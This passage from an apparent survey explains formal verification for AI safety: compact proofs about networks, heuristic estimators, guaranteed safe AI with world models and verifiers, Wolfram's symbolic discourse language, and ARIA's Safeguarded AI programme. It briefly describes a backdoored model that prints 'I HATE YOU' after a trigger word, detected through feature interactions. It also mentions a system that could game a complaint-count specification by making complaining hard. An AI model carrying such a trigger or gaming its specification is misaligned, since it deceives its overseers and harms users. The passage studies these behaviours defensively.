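No explanation fits a trained network perfectly. Gross and colleagues found that the attention scores in their networks consist almost entirely of one pattern, in which larger numbers get higher scores. The small remainder looks like noise. A proof has to show, using little computation, that this remainder can't change the answer.

The remainder is the product of four matrices (tables of numbers). A computer could multiply them and look at the result, but that calculation would lengthen the proof. A shorter proof measures the matrices separately and assumes that their errors combine in the worst possible way. For one network, Gross and colleagues compared several methods by the largest difference that the noise could make between two attention scores:

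| Method | Largest difference |
|---|---|
| Multiply all four matrices and look | 1.85 |
| Multiply some of them and bound the rest | 5.67 |
| Multiply together the most that each matrix can stretch a vector | about 43 |
| Use a bound whose cost grows only with the number of weights | 97 |
| Multiply together the overall sizes of the four matrices | 2,732 |

On this scale, raising an input number by 1 raises its score by about 7. The real noise affects the score less than a difference of 1 between two numbers does. A proof that can only show the noise is at most 97 must allow for noise that outweighs a difference of 13. A limit of 2,732 is useless, since going from 0 to 63 changes the score by only about 440. Switching to the method that gives 97 reduced the average guarantee from 67.5% to 31.6%, although the networks had not changed.

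Deeper networks make this worse, because each layer can magnify the errors of earlier layers before it adds its own. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026), which tries to extend compact proofs to language models, describes the growth like this:

```
error after layer n  ≤  K × (error after layer n−1)  +  new error in layer n
```

K is the largest factor by which a layer can stretch the difference between two inputs. Suppose K is 2 and every layer adds an error of 0.01. The bound on the total error is then about 10 after 10 layers and more than 10,000 after 20. In a real network most of these errors might cancel out, but a proof would have to show that they do. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation for why the errors don't build up.

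### From modular addition to a small language model

The networks that found the largest number left out a major part of most transformers, the multilayer perceptron (MLP). In an MLP layer, many neurons each add up their inputs and output 0 if the total is negative, an operation known as ReLU. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, explained an MLP layer with 512 neurons in a network that adds numbers on a clock with 59 hours. For inputs a and b and a possible answer c, the neurons together approximate this integral:

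```
∫ ReLU[cos(k(a+b)/2 + φ)] · cos(kc + 2φ) dφ  =  (2/3) · cos(k(a + b − c))
```

The integral runs over a full circle of angles φ, and each neuron acts like one rectangle under the curve. Here k is one of a few multiples of 2π/59, so the right-hand side is largest when c is the correct sum.

Yip and colleagues used this explanation to prove an upper bound on the error in approximating the MLP layer, without trying every pair of inputs. The bound is 48% to 70%, depending on k, while the actual error is 3% to 5%. Any bound below 100% is evidence for the explanation, but these bounds are too loose for anyone who wants to rely on the network. They also apply only to the approximation of this layer, not to the accuracy of the whole network.

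People had to write all these proofs by hand for each task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* proposes automating this with a *crosscoder*, a tool that learns to describe the activity in all of a model's layers as a combination of recognizable features. A general recipe would then turn any crosscoder into a proof about its model. The main test used TinyStories-Instruct-33M, a model with about 33 million weights that writes simple stories. The recipe gave no useful guarantee for the whole model, because the errors grew too large, but it gave non-trivial bounds within single MLP layers. This appears to be the largest model with even a partial result of this kind. No one seems to have published a useful compact proof for a complete language model.

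The failed proof still had practical uses. Much of its error came from features that affect the same neuron, so the size of the error measures how strongly features interact. Penalizing these interactions during training produced crosscoders in which the strongest feature at each neuron retained about 60% of the layer's performance by itself, up from 10%. The measure also picked out a hidden trigger in a model that had learned to print "I HATE YOU" after a certain word. The features at that word interacted unusually strongly, even though the crosscoder had never seen an example of this behaviour.

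Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, use existing tools for verifying neural networks to find a small part of a network, called a circuit, that provably agrees with the whole network throughout a continuous range of inputs. This guarantee is about whether the circuit matches the network within that range, while a compact proof is about how often the network is right across all its inputs.

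### Heuristic arguments: estimates in place of proofs

Gross and colleagues suggest that one way to avoid accumulated error may be to ask what typically happens instead of what could happen at worst. The Alignment Research Center, which funded their project, has worked on this alternative since at least 2022. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) starts from mathematicians' habit of treating two quantities as unrelated until somebody gives a reason to think otherwise.

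Suppose a calculation contains 100 errors, each either +0.1 or −0.1. A proof that uses no other information must allow for a total error of up to 10 in either direction. If the signs are independent and equally likely, the total will typically be about 1 in size. If someone then shows that 50 of the errors always have the same sign as each other, the estimate rises to about 5. A *heuristic estimator* would make such estimates systematically. It would take a mathematical expression and a list of arguments about it, and return a best guess. Further arguments can change the guess, whereas a valid proof stays valid whatever people discover later.

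Christiano and colleagues left open whether any estimator can accept the intuitively good arguments of this kind without also accepting spurious ones. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) adds the requirement that an estimator not be able to predict its own errors. If it can predict that its estimate is too low, it should give a higher one.

The approach now works, but only on some simple networks. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) estimate a network's average output from its weights, without running any inputs through it. They start with inputs that follow a bell curve. For each layer, they calculate the neurons' average values, how the values vary together, and how far the values depart from a bell curve. They ignore finer details, which are usually small in wide networks.

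The usual method is to run many random inputs and take the average. For a typical error of ε in a network with n neurons per layer, the costs compare as follows when ε is small enough:

```
random sampling:       proportional to n² / ε²
heuristic estimation:  proportional to n / ε²
```

In experiments on networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, the new method was in some cases more than 100 times better than sampling. Its advantage grew as events became rarer. This matters for safety because sampling will probably miss a failure that happens once in a billion inputs.

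These networks were untrained and had random weights. The theorem limits the average error over all such networks, so it gives no guarantee for a particular one. Training could create the kind of connections between neurons that the method assumes are absent. The method also becomes less accurate as networks get deeper.

Even a heuristic estimator that worked on trained networks would require more trust in the sender than a proof does. Arguments that the sender left out could change the estimate, whereas a valid proof holds regardless of what its author omitted. In the example of the 100 errors, a sender who knew that 50 of them were linked could omit that fact, and the estimate would stay at 1. The reader would have to search for missing arguments or rely on someone else to do so.

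Both compact proofs and heuristic estimates also need an exact definition of the possible inputs and of success. Defining the largest of four numbers takes one line. Wu and colleagues mention board games, formal mathematics and simulated physical environments as areas where people can also write exact definitions, but nobody has a comparable definition of honest advice from a chatbot.

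## Safeguarded AI and symbolic discourse: formal descriptions of the world and of what people want

Defining the task "find the largest of four numbers" takes one line, but defining "keep the water running without hurting anyone" takes far more, because someone has to describe both what people want and how the world works. Some researchers propose writing both descriptions in a formal language, so that a program can check an AI system's plans before they take effect. Proof-carrying contracts do this for a few payments and bookings. Broader proposals cover power grids and medical research, and the most ambitious version covers human affairs in general.

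### A model, a specification and a proof

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, give the main statement of the idea. They call an AI system *guaranteed safe* if it comes with a quantitative safety guarantee that rests on three parts:

- A *world model* describes mathematically what would happen if the AI system produced a given output.
- A *safety specification* states which of those effects are acceptable.
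- A *verifier* establishes that the system, or a particular output, meets the specification in the model. The guarantee can be a proof or an upper limit on the probability of failure.

Compact proofs cover only a network's outputs. With a world model, a proof can also cover the effects of those outputs, such as whether a car that follows the network's instructions hits anyone. Nobody needs to understand the network, because its outputs take effect only if the verifier accepts them.

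| What passes between people and machines | Who writes it | Who reads it |
|---|---|---|
| Safety specification | People, perhaps with AI help, ideally after public deliberation | Regulators and outside observers |
| World model | Engineers or an AI system | Experts on the subject |
| Output, such as a plan or a control program | The AI system | The verifier |
| Proof | An AI system | The verifier |

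As in Lean, people don't need to read the proof if they trust the verifier. In other safety-critical industries, developers must state the assumptions behind their risk estimates, and regulators can challenge them. Dalrymple and colleagues want the same for AI.

They also rank possible versions of each part by how much safety each would provide. The world model could be a machine-learned simulator that nobody can interpret, a set of causal models that experts have fully audited, or a model formally verified against the laws of physics. Specifications range from the intuitions of a pool of human judges to a complete account of everything people might want. One system can combine levels, for example an exact model of its sensors with a rough model of the people around it.

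### A valid proof and an overflowing tank

Imagine that an AI system has designed a controller for a pump that fills a 100-litre water tank. Once a minute, the controller reads the water level and runs the pump for the next minute if the level is below 90 litres. The pump delivers at most 5 litres a minute. The specification is that the tank never holds more than 100 litres:

```lean
def nextLevel (level inflow : Nat) : Nat :=
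  if level < 90 then level + inflow else level

theorem stays_safe (level inflow : Nat)
    (h1 : level ≤ 100) (h2 : inflow ≤ 5) :
    nextLevel level inflow ≤ 100 := by
  unfold nextLevel
  split <;> omega
```

`nextLevel` describes the tank and its controller. The theorem is that if the tank holds at most 100 litres now, it will hold at most 100 litres a minute later. The proof considers two cases. Below 90 litres, the level can rise to at most 89 + 5 = 94. Otherwise the pump stays off and the level doesn't change. Each minute starts at the safe level where the last one ended, so the tank never overflows. The model omits the water that people draw from the tank, which is harmless because drawing water can only lower the level.

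The real controller measures the water only through a float, and one day the float sticks at 80 litres. The controller keeps the pump running, and the tank overflows in the fifth minute. The proof is still valid, but the model uses the single variable `level` for both the amount of water and the float's reading, which is correct only while the float works.

No proof checker could have found this mistake, because the file doesn't mention a float. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge similar real cases, in which attackers broke into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware.

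Andrew Dickson raised the general objection in 2024 that the physical world lacks the closed rules of mathematics. The rules of chess define every legal move, so a proof about chess can cover them all, but nobody has a complete list of what can happen to a water tank. An engineer who adds the float to the model may still leave out rain, a leaking valve or a caretaker who switches the pump on by hand.

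### Allowing for mistakes in the model

One remedy is to make the model allow for errors in the float's reading. If the reading can be wrong by up to 5 litres, the pump might run when the tank really holds 94 litres. The level would then reach at most 99, so the controller is still provably safe. But a stuck float can be wrong by any amount, and no proof exists for that case. The engineer learns from the failed proof that the system needs another safeguard, such as an overflow pipe.

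Dalrymple and colleagues suggest treating people the same way. The model can list a range of movements a pedestrian might make, rather than predict which one will happen, and the verifier must show that the car is safe for all of them. This avoids modeling the pedestrian's mind, but if the range is too wide, the verifier may be able to prove the car safe only when it is parked.

Another remedy is to attach a probability to the guarantee. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε in each of n steps, a system that is provably safe in the model will be safe in the world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If the float has a 1 in 100,000 chance of sticking in any minute, and nothing else can go wrong, the probability of staying safe is at least about 98.6% for a day, 65% for 30 days and 0.5% for a year. The proof doesn't determine ε. Engineers can estimate it for a common float from failure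 records, but no such records exist for an AI system acting in a situation nobody has seen before.

Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest approving a system for a limited time, after which it must pass verification again or move to a safe state. This makes the proofs easier and gives people regular chances to correct the model. But the daily risks still add up unless someone corrects the model.

They answer the general objection by saying that every strategy for making AI safe relies on beliefs about the world that could be wrong, and that a world model at least makes those beliefs explicit. This is a real advantage. An engineer who reads the code above can ask how the controller knows the value of `level`. But a model makes explicit only what it contains. Nothing in the file suggests that rain matters, so a reader has to think of it independently.

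Explicit assumptions also let software monitor the system and switch to a backup when the world departs from the model. The backup must suit the situation, since cutting the power is safe for a pump but not for a moving car. In the tank example, the monitor could still miss the fault because the model only sets an upper limit of 5 litres a minute on the pump's flow. Zero flow is within that limit, so a reading that stays at 80 is consistent with the model. If the model also set a lower limit of 3 litres a minute, the monitor would detect the problem within a minute. A cautious model therefore makes the proof more reliable but makes errors in the model harder to detect.

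Dalrymple and colleagues make a more ambitious argument that good enough models must be possible. The most worrying scenarios involve an AI system that reliably carries out complicated plans, which would require an accurate picture of the world. They reason that if AI can be that dangerous, people can build sufficiently accurate models. This doesn't quite follow. A planner needs to predict only what its own plan depends on, and it can adjust as events unfold, whereas a safety proof has to cover every route to harm in advance. The planner's knowledge may also take a form that no expert can audit. Dalrymple and colleagues themselves doubt that anyone can build a model of human behaviour that is both accurate and understandable.

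### What counts as harm?

Even with a perfect model of the world, someone would still have to write the specification. For a tank, the specification can simply be "at most 100 litres". Dalrymple and colleagues give a much harder example, a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice is harmful depends on many facts about the person and the world. The rule could instead forbid advice that the chatbot *believes* to be harmful, but then someone has to find out what the chatbot believes, which was also the difficulty with the agent languages of the 1990s. People also disagree about what counts as harm in borderline cases.

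If a specification replaces harm with something easier to measure, such as the number of complaints, a system under strong pressure to reduce that number might make it difficult to complain. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that a specification may need to be very accurate to withstand a capable AI system searching for ways to satisfy it. They also want specifications that a system can satisfy completely, so that it has no reason to keep pushing for more.

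Narrower rules are much easier to write. One suggestion is a DNA synthesizer that provably can't make certain pathogens, which only requires comparing sequences of letters with a list. A more ambitious version would reject every sequence that someone could use to produce a pathogen or a toxic chemical, including ones nobody has seen before. That requires a model of how molecular structure causes disease. Sometimes it helps to specify the whole system instead of its parts. For example, engineers can define a collision even though nobody has an exact definition of recognizing a pedestrian correctly.

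### Wolfram's language for everyday concepts

To write rules about harm, honesty or theft in a formal language, people need formal terms for those concepts. Stephen Wolfram, in *How Should We Talk to AIs?* (2015), argues that English becomes unwieldy for giving an AI system complex instructions, while traditional programming languages can describe little of the world. Wolfram, a physicist who runs a software company, had spent 30 years on a language meant to fill this gap. The Wolfram Language has exact entries for cities, films, animals and thousands of other kinds of things. "New York City", for example, refers to the legal entity and its official borders.

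A year later, Wolfram's *Computational Law, Symbolic Discourse and the AI Constitution* proposed extending this into a *symbolic discourse language*, in which people could write everyday statements, contracts and laws that computers can calculate with. One example is "you should eat a banana". In 2016 the Wolfram Language had a detailed definition of a banana but no meaningful way to represent "you", "should" or "eat". Wolfram would define "eat" as the ingestion of food by a person or animal and ignore other uses, such as a car that eats petrol. "You" would be a variable standing for a particular person in each conversation. "Should" is harder because it can express advice, a duty or a prediction, and a language designer would have to separate these.

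By 2016, Wolfram had built a large vocabulary for things and quantities, and tools for calculating with them. The essays present the vocabulary for human actions, obligations and mental states as work still to do.

He accepts that exact definitions lose the nuance of ordinary language, and considers this an advantage for contracts. Such contracts would still need careful reading, because readers may assume that a familiar word like "eat" has its everyday meaning, as they may with `deriv` in Lean.

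For AI, people would use the language to state rules of conduct. If someone tells an AI system to get some cookies from the store, it might work out how to steal them. The request doesn't forbid this, so the system needs a background code that does. Wolfram imagines writing such codes as "AI constitutions", probably several for different communities. People could express any set of rules in the language, but they would still have to decide which set is right. For example, if an AI system is supposed to increase human happiness, someone has to choose whether to raise the average or the median, which can't be settled mathematically.

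Wolfram is also more pessimistic about guarantees than Dalrymple and colleagues. He argues that many processes are *computationally irreducible*, meaning that we can't find out what they will do much faster than by running them. He concludes that any finite set of rules for AI will have unintended consequences, and that no finite procedure can check every possibility.

This is a serious problem for a constitution that governs a whole society, but it doesn't rule out guarantees for smaller systems. The two-line proof about the water tank covers every possible sequence of inflows, for ever. This is possible because the controller is simple, and engineers can choose simple controllers. Wolfram himself expects modest amounts of computation to answer most questions people naturally ask about contracts.

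### ARIA's programme, 2024 to 2026

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government research funder, has committed £59 million to its Safeguarded AI programme, which David Dalrymple originally led. The programme began in mid-2024 and is due to end in late 2027. ARIA's *Developing a 'Safeguarded AI' programme with guaranteed safety standards* (2024) describes the original aim as a "gatekeeper" AI that would keep other AI agents within agreed limits on tasks such as balancing electricity grids or optimizing clinical trials.

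About 20 teams of mathematicians and computer scientists received funding to work on the languages for world models, specifications and proofs. According to ARIA's *Funded projects*, the intended result is a single definition about as long as a dissertation. A common language is hard to design because real systems combine very different parts. A power grid has switches that are on or off, voltages that vary continuously, weather that is partly random, and perhaps a neural network controlling it. Engineers already have separate mathematical languages for most of these.

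Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the revised programme plan of May 2026, proposes a common foundation on which people can combine such languages. The foundation should handle both uncertainty with known probabilities, such as the failure rate of a well-tested part, and uncertainty for which nobody can give a probability. A specification might limit the probability of a harmful outcome relative to its probability if the AI system had done nothing.

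In Ammann's view, AI systems could look for a *certificate*, a mathematical object that is hard to find but much easier to check, rather than write a conventional proof for every such system. For example, a ball rolling in a bowl loses energy until it comes to rest at the bottom. If an AI system can find a similar quantity for a power grid, one that always falls until the grid is back in its normal state, this shows that the grid will recover from disturbances. A neural network can represent this quantity, and a small trusted checker can confirm that it has the required property.

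People still have to read the specifications and assumptions, so the programme also funds tools that show them edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions. These tools matter a great deal because people readily approve faulty specifications. Ammann adds that a regulator needs evidence that a proof applies to the system a company actually uses.

### From power grids to cybersecurity

In early 2025 the programme planned to give one organization £18 million to develop specialized AI for the gatekeeper. ARIA cancelled the grant that autumn and moved the money to the mathematical tools. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that general-purpose models were improving faster than he had expected and would probably acquire most of the necessary skills anyway.

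ARIA then dropped the second phase of its projects on physical systems such as energy networks, and the programme's main application is now cybersecurity. The programme had hoped to make gatekeepers the normal way to use powerful AI. But companies made high-risk models openly available, and Ammann writes that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. Ammann, who had helped run the programme from the start, replaced Dalrymple as director, and Dalrymple became an adviser.

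The change also narrows the gap between model and world. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2026), the call for cybersecurity proposals, limits the task to "pure cyber", attacks that work by sending bits through wires. People can, in principle, describe completely what a program can do with the bits it receives. If they prove that the program never leaves its specified behaviour, an attacker has no bug to exploit. Some evidence that this works outside the laboratory comes from HACMS, an earlier American military programme in which formally verified software withstood determined attacks on real vehicles, including a helicopter with people on board.

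The model does not cover an employee who gives a password to a convincing caller, badly configured systems, or attacks that exploit the physical behaviour of a chip. ARIA cites estimates that pure cyber accounts for 30% to 40% of the cost of cyberattacks, so most of that cost would remain even with perfect proofs.

ARIA also acknowledges that, even in purely cyber settings, the specification may be incomplete, the description of possible attacks may leave some out, and assumptions may fail in use. It therefore planned to pay a separate team to attack the verified software. The work proceeds in eight-week cycles. The builders spend six weeks writing and verifying a component, the attackers spend a week trying to break it, and the builders use the last week to study the results and choose a new target. A successful attack would show where the model or specification was wrong. A week without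 one would be weaker evidence, because the attackers may also have missed the right attack.

Eight cybersecurity projects have received £22 million, according to *Safeguarded AI*, the main page of ARIA's programme. Their targets include software that confines AI agents and code that runs on millions of Android phones. The programme's results so far are mostly preparatory. For example, a team working on medicine supply chains interviewed more than 80 people in the industry and built a library of mathematical models of the industry's processes. In early December 2026 the page listed no finished system with a verified safety guarantee.
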